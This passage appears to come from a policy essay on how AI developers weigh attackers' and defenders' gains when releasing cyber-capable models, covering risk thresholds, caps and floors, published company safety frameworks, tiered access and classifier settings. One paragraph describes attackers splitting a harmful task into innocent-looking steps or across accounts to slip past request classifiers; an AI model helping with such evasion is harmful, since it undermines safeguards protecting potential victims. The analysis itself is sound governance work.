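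But some defensive gains matter more than cured headaches. A repair that prevents a ransomware attack on a hospital may save lives, so there can be deaths on both sides of the decision. People also accept small risks of killing someone for minor comforts, as when they drive to a pharmacy for headache pills. The argument for ruling out catastrophes first is most convincing when the benefits are mostly financial and the harm from the catastrophe is mostly deaths.

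### When averages do not settle

Subtracting harm from benefit requires knowing the average harm, and for some kinds of risk that average depends almost entirely on outcomes nobody has seen. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion, a 0.1% chance of losing $10 trillion, a 0.01% chance of losing $100 trillion, and so on. Each entry adds $10 billion to the average, so the average keeps growing for as long as the list continues. If each tenfold larger loss were instead a hundred times less likely, the average would settle at about $11 billion.

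A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks only slowly as they become more extreme. Weitzman (2009) showed in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* how such tails can overwhelm cost-benefit analysis, a result that became known as the dismal theorem.

The proof starts from the fact that people have only limited data for estimating how widely future outcomes could vary. If they allow for every spread consistent with the data, extreme outcomes become more probable, and the distribution has a fat tail even if it would have a thin one with the spread known. The proof also assumes that the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as a person's consumption approaches zero. Under these assumptions, the expected value of one more guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite, so society should give up almost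 any amount of consumption today for a tiny amount of certain consumption later.

Weitzman's main example was climate change. From 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, he derived a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of warming above 20°C, but called these figures "wildly uncertain". To get a finite answer, he put a large but limited value on avoiding the end of civilisation, much as governments put a value on a statistical life. The result of the cost-benefit analysis then depends heavily on that value.

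Nordhaus (2010) argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Other economists objected that an infinite price for the first tiny unit of insurance does not justify spending everything. Once society has set aside a reserve, nobody faces zero consumption, so the next unit has only a finite value. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, replied that this argument works only if the reserve would survive the catastrophe, and that the problem returns if no policy can guarantee that.

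Millner finds the objection to the theorem's treatment of extreme poverty much stronger. Other reasonable formulas limit how bad a catastrophe can be, which removes the infinite result. But someone still has to choose the limit. Asking the public might not settle it, because Millner shows that society's combined valuation can be infinite even when every individual's is finite. A very small number of extremely risk-averse people can determine the total.

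Dollar losses from cyberattacks can't exceed the world's wealth, so the average loss is finite. But it can still depend on the largest loss an analyst includes. In the list above, including losses up to $10 trillion gives an expected harm of $20 billion, and including losses up to $100 trillion gives $30 billion. The $10 billion difference is more than four times the net benefit of public release in the invented example.

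A developer using a risk threshold avoids this difficulty because it needs to know only how likely losses are to exceed the threshold, not by how much. It still needs that probability, though, and Weitzman argues that we can learn little from experience about how likely extreme events are. Fat tails therefore weaken the case for subtracting expected harms from expected benefits more than they strengthen the case for a threshold.

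### Sudden changes at the line

A small change in estimated harm near a threshold can reverse a release decision. Suppose the developer accepts at most a 0.1% chance of a net loss above $250 billion, and defenders-first release carries a 1% chance of disaster. If the disaster would cost $249 billion, the developer releases the model, with an expected net benefit of about $14.2 billion a year. If it would cost $251 billion, the developer withholds the model, even though the extra $2 billion adds only $20 million to the expected harm.

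The same limit allows a 0.09% chance of losing $10 trillion, which has an expected cost of $9 billion, but forbids a 1% chance of losing $260 billion, which has an expected cost of $2.6 billion.

Koessler and colleagues warn that thresholds also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. When the data are this poor, a company that wants to release a model can probably find defensible assumptions that turn 0.11% into 0.09%. They suggest that, at least until the estimates improve, crossing a threshold could trigger further tests or a report to the company's board or a regulator instead of deciding whether the model is released. A small error would then only delay the release.

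A developer can also get under a probability limit by splitting one risk into many smaller ones. Smith describes a huge pile of painkillers that contains ten poisoned pills. The chance of picking any particular poisoned pill may be small enough to ignore, even though the chance of picking one of the ten is not. If a developer divided the 1% chance of disaster under public release into twenty kinds of attack, each with a 0.05% chance, all of them would pass a 0.1% limit. The limit therefore has to apply to the combined chance of all losses above the line.

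American regulators of rocket launches have faced a similar question. They used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and the pressure of a blast. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which left the total permitted risk about the same.

Smith prefers to redefine negligible risk so that people could ignore an event only if it would be abnormal, meaning that it would need a special explanation. Someone who spends an hour unprotected in a quarantine ward is unlikely to catch the disease in any particular second, but infection in that second would need no special explanation. They therefore couldn't dismiss the risk by dividing the hour into seconds. By this standard, a developer might be unable to ignore a disaster caused by criminals using a powerful model in the way everyone expected.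 However, regulators would have no number to check, and people may disagree about what is normal for a technology this new.

### How other industries draw the line

Regulators of dangerous industries often set one limit on the risk to any individual and another on the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. Koessler and colleagues report that many set the individual limit at a one-in-a-million chance of death each year.

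Huemer gives an example of why a limit on individual risk is not enough. Under a 10% limit per person, a soldier would be forbidden to shoot one man with a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, but allowed to destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because each resident would face only a 10% risk. A model used worldwide raises the same problem, since it could cause a disaster that was very unlikely to harm any particular person.

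For accidents with many victims, regulators can draw a frequency-fatality curve, which lowers the permitted frequency of an accident as the number of deaths rises. A curve partly solves the problem of the single line, because a $10 trillion disaster would face a much stricter limit than a $260 billion one.

Regulators draw very different curves. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The highest limit comes from British rules for transporting dangerous substances, under which anything above one in 10,000 is unacceptable. The lowest comes from Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels, under which anything above one in a billion is unacceptable. A one-in-ten-million yearly risk of 1,000 deaths would be acceptable under the British rules but 100 times the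 Swiss threshold for unacceptable risk.

By these standards, a 0.1% limit on the chance of an AI disaster looks very lenient. For a disaster that would kill 20,000 people, the Dutch nuclear formula described earlier would permit a yearly chance of only one in 400 billion, and no developer could show that a model's risk was that low.

But a nuclear plant is one site among many, while a model may have users all over the world. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should be stricter when it covers fewer kinds of accident or a shorter period, because it covers a smaller share of the total risk. A limit for one plant is therefore a poor guide to the limit for a technology used worldwide.

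Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries. Some looked at the risks people already accept, for example when they drive, and a few calculated costs and benefits. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should always count benefits when they set a limit, even if those benefits can't justify exceeding it later. This makes the limit less arbitrary, but it also builds in a judgment about how much catastrophe risk the benefits are worth. The regulator makes that judgment in advance for a typical case, so it may be wrong for a model that is unusually good at defence.

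Many industries set two risk limits instead of one. Above the upper limit, the activity may not go ahead, whatever it would cost to make it safer. Below the lower limit, operators don't have to reduce the risk further. Between the two, they must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The scheme began with a 1974 British law. In the British nuclear industry, a plant's risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million a year.

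Suppose a regulator set the upper line at a 2% chance of a net loss above $250 billion and the lower line at 0.01%. In the invented example, both forms of release carry a 1% chance of such a loss, so they would fall between the lines. Replacing public release with defenders-first release would cut the expected harm from disaster by $5 billion and also improve the results in the other two states, so the developer would have to do it. Withholding the model would remove the remaining $3 billion of expected harm from disaster but give up $16.74 billion of net benefit in the other states, about 5.6 times as much. The developer could release the model to defenders first if the regulator considered a ratio above three grossly disproportionate, but would have to withhold it if the regulator set that threshold at ten.

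Between the two lines, the scheme is subtraction with extra weight given to catastrophe. Its supporters value the constant pressure to reduce risk. Critics say it is vague, makes people too cautious and holds back innovation. The result depends heavily on how regulators interpret "grossly", and two honest regulators could choose very different ratios.

### Many releases, each under the limit

A limit that seems strict for one release can allow a large risk over many. If 20 releases each carry an independent 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2%. If ten developers each make four releases a year for five years, that is 200 releases, and the chance rises to about 18%. To keep it below 1%, the chance for each release would have to stay below about 0.005%.

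These figures assume that the risks are independent, but they may not be. The 0.1% might mostly reflect doubt about whether a catastrophic attack of this kind is possible. In that case, 20 similar releases might carry little more risk than one, since they would all be safe or all be dangerous. Real releases probably fall between these two cases.

Buchak's point about repeated gambles can reassure a developer that wants a good total result, but not one that wants never to cause a catastrophe.

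Huemer considers this accumulation a serious flaw in thresholds. Two actions can each be permissible whether or not the other is done, yet doing both can be forbidden. Applying the limit to the whole series would avoid this, but someone would have to decide whose actions belong to the series. Huemer uses criminal trials as an example. If a court system may accept only a fixed total chance of punishing an innocent person, juries must demand more proof as the number of trials grows. If each juror has a separate allowance, the proof needed to convict a defendant depends on which trials the jurors have already served on.

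AI companies could likewise have separate risk allowances or share one. If each has its own, the total permitted risk grows with the number of companies. If they share one, an early release of little value could use it up and block a later model that would help defenders much more. A regulator could divide a shared allowance according to benefit, but it would then have to compare benefits again.

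The period a risk limit covers matters as much as the number of releases it covers. Aviation regulators limit risk per hour of flight, and nuclear regulators limit it per year of a reactor's operation. A limit per model would not account for how long people use the model, while a yearly limit could let a developer accept the same risk again every year.

Huemer's own solution is to give up lexical priority and treat catastrophe as extremely, but not infinitely, important. A 0.1% chance of a harm would count a thousandth as much as the certain harm. Twenty such risks would count twenty times as much as one, with no sudden change at any threshold. However, a large enough benefit could again justify any risk, which is what people who want a threshold are trying to prevent.

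### When defence makes catastrophe less likely

Withholding a model still carries risk if attackers can cause a disaster with other models. The next table uses new invented figures to separate that risk from the effects of this model.

| | Withholding | Defenders-first release | Public release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chance of disaster without this model | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Added by attackers' use of it | 0 | 0.2% | 0.9% |
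| Removed by defenders' use of it | 0 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| **Resulting chance of disaster** | **0.5%** | **0.4%** | **1.0%** |

A limit of 0.1% on the risk that attackers add would force the developer to withhold the model, even though withholding makes a disaster more likely than defenders-first release does. The limit must therefore apply to the net change in the probability of disaster. Defenders-first release meets this limit because it lowers the probability by 0.1 percentage points, while public release exceeds it by raising the probability by 0.5 points.

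Counting defensive benefits in this way is consistent with lexical priority, because the developer is weighing one chance of catastrophe against another and does not count prevented fraud. Even strict priority would favour releasing to defenders first on these figures.

If the total chance of disaster had to stay below 0.1%, the rule would rule out all three options. Roy's safety-first rule would still select one, because it favours the option with the lowest chance of disaster, which is again defenders-first release.

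The developer should measure these changes in percentage points, not as proportions of existing risks. Koessler and colleagues note that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Halving a one-in-a-million risk does not make up for adding a 0.2% risk.

Catastrophes of different kinds are harder to combine. A model might make a collapse of the banking system less likely and a deliberate epidemic more likely. The principle of "globally at least equivalent", which allows a reduction in one risk to offset an increase in another, might permit the model's release. Adding the probabilities would treat the two disasters as interchangeable, although the banking collapse would mostly cause financial losses and the epidemic would mostly kill people. Ziosi and colleagues consider it an open question whether a single unacceptable risk should make a whole model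 unacceptable.

Using net probability also lets developers argue for release in a new way, by claiming that their model makes a disaster less likely. This claim is hard to disprove because a disaster that defenders prevent leaves little evidence. A cautious regulator could give full credit only for protection already in place, such as patches users have installed, and require a margin of safety for any other claimed protection.

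A release can raise the chance of catastrophe for several months before lowering it. Protection takes longer to arrive in biology than in cybersecurity, so a model that reduced the risk of biological disaster over ten years could still exceed the limit in its first year. Koessler and colleagues note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so a one-year limit could also miss part of the danger.

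Developers can sometimes reduce the risk without giving up the benefits. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies still released the models. A risk threshold encourages this approach because developers can count a model's benefits to medicine again once safeguards bring its risk below the threshold.

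## Separate thresholds for attackers' and defenders' gains

Risk thresholds usually cover only catastrophes, so a developer that meets them can still release a model that assists a lot of fraud, as long as the model prevents more. A stricter rule limits how much a release can help attackers, sets a separate minimum for how much it must help defenders, and does not let one offset the other.

Decision theorists call this kind of rule non-compensatory because doing well on one test can't make up for failing another. Driving tests usually work this way, so a candidate who runs a red light fails even with a perfect score on the written test.

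### A cap and a floor

In the full version of the rule, a release has to meet both of these conditions:

- expected harm caused ≤ cap
- expected harm averted ≥ floor

If no form of release meets both thresholds, the developer withholds the model. The floor applies only to releases because the invented example measures averted harm relative to withholding, so withholding itself averts no harm.

Suppose the developer in that example sets the cap at $10 billion a year and the floor at $15 billion.

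| Option | Expected harm caused, $ billion | Expected harm averted, $ billion | Under the cap of 10? | Above the floor of 15? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Public release | 29.6 | 31.8 | No | Yes |
| Defenders-first release | 9.3 | 23.04 | Yes | Yes |

The developer chooses defenders-first release. Public release would fail even if its benefit to defenders grew tenfold, to $318 billion a year. For public release to pass, the developer would have to cut its harm by about two thirds, for instance with safeguards that stop attackers from using the model.

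Defenders-first release passes narrowly: it would fail if the expected harm were 8% higher, or if the probability of disaster rose from 1% to 1.25%, with the increase taken from the probability of "attackers lead". If harms are instead subtracted from benefits, the same release is better than withholding until the probability of disaster reaches about 5.5%.

A developer can also use the cap without the floor. A model that helps attackers a little and defenders not at all would then pass, which a floor is meant to prevent. But a floor makes little sense for a translation program that helps neither side, so a developer would probably apply it only to models that come close to the cap.

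The two conditions do not rank the options that meet them. Suppose new safeguards reduced the harm from public release to $9.9 billion and the benefit to $25 billion. Public release and defenders-first release would then both meet the conditions, and the developer would need another way to choose between them. Public release would avert more harm and have the larger net benefit, but it would also cause more harm than defenders-first release. Choosing by net benefit would again let defenders' gains offset attackers' gains, though only below the cap on harm.

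A floor that rises with the harm would also let benefits offset harm again. A developer might require every release to avert at least two dollars of harm for each dollar it causes. Defenders-first release averts about $2.48 per dollar and public release about $1.07, so the choice in the example stays the same. But without a cap, a large enough benefit could justify any amount of harm. The developer would be subtracting harm from benefit with a harm weight of two, counting each dollar of harm caused twice.

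### Reasons to give no credit for benefits

The main argument for separate thresholds is that developers can estimate harm more reliably than benefit. Testers can observe whether a model breaks into a simulated network, but not the attacks that a patch prevented. The developer usually makes these estimates and earns money from a release, so it has a motive to be optimistic when the evidence is weak.

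If public release actually averted $20 billion of harm instead of $31.8 billion, it would do $9.6 billion more harm than good. A developer using subtraction could make this look like a small net benefit by overstating the harm averted by half, but the exaggeration would not help it under a cap.

The developer could still understate the harm caused, though, and under a cap all the incentive to distort falls on that one estimate. If defenders-first release really caused $11 billion of harm, the developer would need to understate it by only about 9% to get under the limit.

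The argument is also weaker for dollars than for abilities. Anterola and colleagues got success rates of 60% and 8.4% for the same kind of attack, depending on the method, and a dollar estimate of the harm caused would carry the same uncertainty. Tests of what a model can do are more reliable, but researchers can run them for both sides. Heldt and colleagues counted successful repairs in much the same way as successful attacks. Nobody can measure well how much either ability is worth outside the laboratory.

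Victims who get no share of the savings may also find a limit on harm fairer than a favourable net total. But a cap on total harm protects them only indirectly. All $9.3 billion of harm in the example could fall on small hospitals, and defenders-first release would still pass.

### The cost of a fixed cap

A cap can block a model that would lower total harm. If public release averted $318 billion in harm a year and caused $29.6 billion, a developer that obeyed the cap would give up a net benefit of $288.4 billion. Anyone who accepts the cap has to accept this result, because raising the cap for especially useful models would let benefits compensate for harm.

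The developer also has to decide which level of defence to assume when it measures the attackers' gain. In the earlier fraud example, the model led criminals to make 200 extra attempts a year at a $100,000 fraud and also helped defenders cut the success rate from 10% to 8%. The extra attempts add $2 million of harm if the developer assumes the old defences, and $1.6 million if it assumes the improved ones. Total harm falls by $400,000 either way, but the release would meet a $1.8 million cap on the harm added by attackers only if the developer assumed the improved defences.

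Most tests give the higher figure or an even higher one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators run cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing attacks, with no one defending them. A developer that relies on such tests may therefore overestimate what attackers could do against a company whose security staff use the same model.

However, in a fast-moving situation, defenders may not have adopted the model by the time attackers do, so the undefended test may be roughly accurate for the first few weeks. The case for ignoring defence gets weaker the longer defenders have had the model.

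### How companies write their caps

No major developer has published a cap in dollars per year. Besides risk thresholds, the Forum describes three kinds that a company could use. A compute threshold depends on how much computing power went into training, and a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. An outcome-based threshold depends on how much the model contributes to a specified damaging event.

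Compute is easier to measure than capability or risk, but it is a poor guide to danger. People care about risk, but companies can hardly estimate it, so most have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise. The Forum finds that companies' cyber thresholds typically cover either models that let people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks or models that can carry out a whole attack without human help.

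The table summarises thresholds that the Forum collected from six member companies in January 2026. Where a company has several levels, the table gives one to illustrate the approach.

| Company | Ability or outcome that crosses the threshold | Role of defence in the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helps a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation, beyond what public tools allow | None |
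| Anthropic (before its February 2026 rewrite) | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | None |
| Google DeepMind | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | None |
| Meta | Exploits critical unknown flaws "before defenders can find and patch them" | Defenders' speed is part of the test |
| Microsoft (High) | Gives meaningful help to people of low to medium skill with highly disruptive attacks | None |
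| OpenAI (High) | "Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | One route to the threshold involves "reasonably hardened" targets |

Google DeepMind's wording comes closest to the cap in the invented example, because expected harm combines how likely an attack is with how much damage it does. The wording links that harm to help with attacks, which suggests that the company is counting only the attackers' gains. The word "additional" could support a narrower reading, under which harm counts only if it exceeds what defenders with the same model would prevent. The two readings would give opposite answers in the example, where public release causes $29.6 billion of expected harm through attacks but lowers total harm by $2.2 billion after counting defenders' gains.

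Under Meta's clause, whether a model crosses the threshold depends on whether attackers can exploit a flaw before defenders patch it. *The Oracle's Gambit* estimates that attackers usually finish first if both sides have Mythos Preview, but that the patch usually ships first if only defenders have it. By these estimates, the model would cross the threshold under public release but not under defenders-first release. That is sensible, but it requires the evaluator to predict how quickly thousands of organisations will repair their software, which is much harder than testing the model.

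Meta has other cyber thresholds that do not depend on a race. One covers an automated break-in to a large, well-protected corporate network, and another covers widespread economic damage from long-running scams. Including scams is unusual, since most companies' thresholds focus on technical attacks. Scams also account for much of the ordinary crime that Anterola and colleagues expected a public model to increase.

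Thresholds that refer to well-protected targets account for defence indirectly. If AI helps companies improve their security, a model needs more skill to break into a "hardened" system, so fewer models reach the threshold. The Forum says there is little agreement about best practice in security, so a company could apply an out-of-date standard and restrict models that no longer threaten well-run networks. It could also set the standard so high that a model capable of ruining most small businesses stayed below the threshold.

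Words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave developers a lot of discretion, as the Forum acknowledges. It also points out in its report that most thresholds focus on attackers with little skill and generally do not consider what elite, well-funded groups could do with a model, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The report leaves open how to compare modest help for many novices with a lot of help for one attacker. A cap in dollars would at least measure both on the same scale.

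Anthropic's entry in the table describes a policy that the company soon replaced. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February, and Anthropic's history of the policy (2026) calls it a comprehensive rewrite. From then until the end of May, the history lists changes to the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research, but none to a threshold for cyberattacks. Under the new version, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models together. These reports could reveal a danger that thresholds for single models miss, since ten models might each stay under a limit that their combined effect exceeds.

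### How OpenAI decides what risk to accept

Companies usually allow the release of a model that crosses a capability threshold, provided the developer adds safeguards and keeps the remaining risk below a limit. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, reports that companies also commit to halting development if dangerous abilities emerge before the necessary protections are ready.

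Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI may not deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm.

To reach the Critical level, a model must be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or to plan and execute new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The 2025 text required OpenAI to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and made no exception for a model that was very good at repairing the same flaws.

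The framework describes cybersecurity as an ability that can help both attackers and defenders, and one reason it gives for the High threshold is that a model could upset the balance between them. But it has no provision for counting the benefits of release against the remaining risk. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI staff, judges whether safeguards are sufficient based on the model's abilities, the associated risks, the strength of the safeguards and the risk that other companies' models already pose.

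Benefits can influence the choice of safeguards once the risk is low enough. The panel tries to recommend measures that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the danger. By that standard, if two safeguards work equally well against attackers, the one that blocks fewer legitimate users is better. This resembles the rule from the previous section, under which a developer compares benefits only among options that are safe enough.

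OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision on whether to deploy a model and may accept any remaining risk. The chief executive also appoints the panel's members and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

"Sufficiently minimize" sets no numerical limit, so the model's value to defenders could influence the person who accepts the remaining risk without that person ever saying so. Two leaders could read the same safety report and reach different decisions because one cared more about delayed patches. Either decision would comply with the text, and an outsider who saw only the decision would find it hard to tell whether the leader had applied a cap or weighed harms against benefits.

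OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to satisfy California and European rules. Under this framework, the company does not deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It considers the scale and probability of harm, the strength of its safeguards and a margin for error. The criteria do not include help to defenders. OpenAI also commits to recording why it found the risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that conclusion. A reviewer would need this record to check whether benefits had played a part.

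The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. By contrast, the governance document covers risks that include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses.

Such definitions can matter more than the size of the cap. If the $10 billion cap in the invented example applied only to damage in the hundreds of billions, it would cover only the disaster state. Public release causes $8 billion of expected harm in that state and defenders-first release causes $3 billion, so both would fall under the cap. The other $21.6 billion of expected harm from public release would not count. Even the lower threshold of $1 billion per incident would exclude most phishing, because millions of small thefts don't count as one incident.

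In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise its *Preparedness Framework*, after early signs that a coming model might reach the Critical level. It then released that model, GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described another framework, still in progress, for written arguments that a training run is safe.

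Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an outside body that helps choose the company's directors. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers need its approval. Anthropic has also clarified that it may pause development even when its policy does not require it to. An outside reviewer could challenge a risk estimate that looked too convenient, but external review does not determine how much weight the company should give to defensive benefits.

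### The missing floor

None of the six thresholds in the table requires a model to help defenders, so a company could meet all six with a model that has no defensive use.

OpenAI comes nearest to setting a minimum for defenders' gains. Its guidelines include contributing to better policies and tools for cyberdefence for a model at the High level, and contributing to pandemic preparedness for a model at the Critical level in biology. OpenAI sets no amount in either case, and the contribution need not come from the model under review. The company could follow the cyberdefence guideline by funding a patching project with money from a model that helped attackers much more than defenders.

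The absence of a floor for defenders' gains can be defended. Customers buy models to write software, answer questions or analyse data, so a developer would have no reason to deny them a nearly harmless model because it repaired few flaws. A floor is more useful when the developer is considering an exception, such as letting security researchers use a model that would otherwise be too dangerous. The developer could then require evidence that those researchers repair a minimum number of serious flaws.

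The Forum's February 2026 report says that firms must weigh defender benefits, but it doesn't recommend a minimum benefit or give a method for the weighing, such as a formula or exchange rate. Its last section treats the acceptable balance of risk and benefit as something developers can't settle alone. They can publish their thresholds and explain their decisions, but the final judgment needs input from security experts, policymakers and others.

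The companies' association tells its members to weigh a model's help to attackers against its help to defenders, but the thresholds those members have published mostly describe help to attackers. Companies tend to consider defence when they decide who may use a model, which requests it answers, and what to do after a rival's release.

### Access for chosen defenders

Tiered access, which gives different groups of users different abilities or safeguards, lets a developer help defenders without changing its cap, because the cap applies to the harm a release causes and vetted users cause less harm. This is why defenders-first release falls under the $10 billion limit in the invented example.

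OpenAI includes "trust-based access" among the arguments that can show a deployment is safe enough. The company must establish that the people who get the model will not use it to cause severe harm. Possible measures include identity checks, limits on each customer's usage, and gradual expansion to wider groups. Strictly, the argument concerns only harm, so a harmless user with no role in defence should qualify as readily as an engineer who protects a power grid.

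In practice, companies also consider what the user will achieve. OpenAI's plan for national cyber defence describes Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that gives approved security experts more capable models with fewer restrictions. It assigns users to tiers by trust, mission need and defensive impact. In non-binding plans from 2024, Anthropic similarly said it would assess a partner's trustworthiness and "the beneficial nature of their use-case" before adjusting its usual safeguards.

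A developer can use benefit in this way and still keep separate thresholds if it first excludes every applicant it does not trust enough, then gives its limited places to those who protect the most people. If it instead accepts a less trustworthy applicant because that applicant protects a great many people, it is weighing harm against benefit for each customer.

Suppose a software maintainer has a 0.1% chance of leaking access and would avert $10 million of harm, while a national telecoms company has a 2% chance and would avert $500 million. If a leak would cost $1 billion, the expected harm is $1 million from the maintainer and $20 million from the telecoms company. Subtracting that harm leaves net benefits of $9 million and $480 million, which favours admitting both. A 1% limit on the chance of a leak would exclude the telecoms company, leaving its customers without the protection.

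The Forum lists several reasons why a developer might misjudge whether applicants are trustworthy. Applicants can fabricate credentials or change employers, and a legitimate organisation may employ someone who wants to misuse the model. Checking people by hand is also slow when thousands apply. If the developer's estimates of trustworthiness are poor, the cap is less secure than it appears, because the developer assumed little harm based partly on its own vetting.

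OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a brief "defender's window" in which AI can give them an advantage, and that they should use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily obtain the same abilities. A developer that believes this has a reason to approve defenders quickly and accept a few more mistakes. A strict cap on expected harm would rule this out if the extra mistakes exceeded it, even if the delay would do much more harm.

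### Trade-offs in single requests

A company that offers a model through its own servers makes a much smaller release decision each time someone uses it. The model can answer fully, answer in part, or refuse. A student, a security engineer and a thief could all ask how an exploit works in the same words.

If the company applied subtraction to a single request, it would answer when

(1 − p) × B > p × H

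where p is the chance that the user is an attacker, B is the harm that the answer would avert if the user is a defender, and H is the harm it would cause if the user is an attacker. If 1% of the people who ask a certain question are attackers, the model should answer unless an attacker would do more than 99 times as much harm as a defender would avert.

Instead of calculating this for every message, companies train their models in a way that has a similar effect. The Forum describes how security experts can compare two answers to an ambiguous question, such as one that details attack techniques and one that explains the attack in order to prevent it. The developer then trains the model to give answers like those the experts preferred. Whenever an expert prefers the less detailed answer, they implicitly judge that hindering attackers is worth withholding useful information from some defenders.

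Another method is to train the model to give the most helpful safe answer to a question that has both good and bad uses. It might explain a type of flaw and how to fix it but leave out working attack code. A partial answer can preserve more of the benefit than a refusal, though defenders sometimes need the attack code too.

Companies also use classifiers, programs that estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be harmful, and block those that score too high. Whoever sets the blocking score decides how many legitimate requests to refuse for each attacker's request blocked. Suppose 100,000 requests for help with exploits include 1,000 from attackers, and the company can choose between two settings.

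| Setting | Attackers' requests blocked | Attackers' requests answered | Defenders' requests blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Lenient | 900 | 100 | 4,950 |
| Strict | 970 | 30 | 19,800 |

Moving from the lenient setting to the strict one stops 70 more attackers' requests but also blocks 14,850 more defenders' requests, or about 212 for each attacker's request stopped. Under subtraction, the company should make the change only if an average attacker's request does more than 212 times as much harm as an average defender's request averts. Under a cap of 50 attackers' requests let through, it would have to choose the strict setting regardless of the effect on defenders.

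A company can set a fixed cap on harm for the model as a whole and still weigh benefits in individual requests. To stay under the cap, it can first block the harmful requests that are least useful to defenders. For example, a request for help hiding malware inside a named company's network is better to block than a question about how to check one's own code for errors. This approach lets more benefit through at the same level of harm.

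A classifier that judges each request separately may still miss an attack. The Forum warns that attackers can divide a harmful task into innocent-looking steps or spread it over several accounts. Each step might have a tiny H and easily satisfy the inequality, even though the finished attack would not. The Forum recommends also considering who the user is and what kind of system the request concerns. The cap on total harm helps too, because it makes the developer responsible for the combined result, not only for whether each answer seemed reasonable.

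### When a rival releases a similar model

A fixed cap on help to attackers becomes harder to justify after another company has released an equally dangerous model. Attackers can use that model instead, so strict safeguards on the model under review may prevent little harm while still hindering defenders.

OpenAI allows for this in a clause on marginal risk. If it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, it may adjust its own safeguards. It must first conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information that supports its claim that they are more protective.

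Such a clause could change the outcome in the invented example. Public release causes $29.6 billion of expected harm, nearly three times the cap. If attackers could do 66.2% of that harm with a rival's model, the harm due to this release would fall to $10 billion, and the release would just pass. The model and the total harm to the public would be the same.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents OpenAI from fully matching the least careful company, but it may not keep standards very high. If the rival's safeguards stopped 40% of attackers' requests and OpenAI's stopped 95%, OpenAI could drop to 45% and still meet the requirement. The limit on how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards therefore has to come mostly from the condition on overall risk. That condition also gets easier to satisfy as more careless models become available, because each new model adds less to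 what attackers already have.

That condition is the only place in OpenAI's written rules where defensive benefits could count directly, because "overall risk" is a net quantity. If looser safeguards helped defenders close more flaws than attackers could exploit, the chance of severe harm might fall, and the change would meet the condition. OpenAI does not say whether it would count defenders' gains this way. But if a competitor gave it a commercial motive to loosen its safeguards, it would have a strong reason to argue that those gains should count.

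Rivals' models also affect decisions outside this clause. OpenAI's advisory group considers the risk those models already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. But when OpenAI decides which dangers to track, it uses a fixed baseline and asks whether people could have caused the same harm with the tools of, for example, 2021. Because the date is fixed, a danger stays on the list no matter how many companies create it.

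## What developers' release decisions in 2026 reveal

Companies' written policies leave much of the weighing to whoever approves a release, and that person rarely explains it in public. But the company's choice of release option is public. Economists often infer people's values from their choices, a method called revealed preference. Someone who pays $3 for a coffee must think it is worth at least $3. A release decision similarly puts bounds on how heavily the developer could have weighed harm, provided that harm was what it was weighing.

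### Working back from a choice to a harm weight

A developer that cares more about the harm it causes than the harm it averts can multiply the harm it causes by a harm weight before subtracting:

weighted net harm = harm weight × harm caused − harm averted

The developer then chooses the option with the lowest weighted net harm. Withholding the model always scores zero. If the weight is one, the calculation is plain subtraction.

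In the invented example, public release averts $8.76 billion more harm a year than defenders-first release but causes $20.3 billion more, so it is better only if the weight on harm caused, relative to harm averted, is below 8.76 ÷ 20.3, or about 0.43. Defenders-first release averts $23.04 billion of harm a year and causes $9.3 billion, so it is better than withholding only if the weight is below 23.04 ÷ 9.3, or about 2.48. The table lists these ranges with other rules that lead to the same choice on the same figures.

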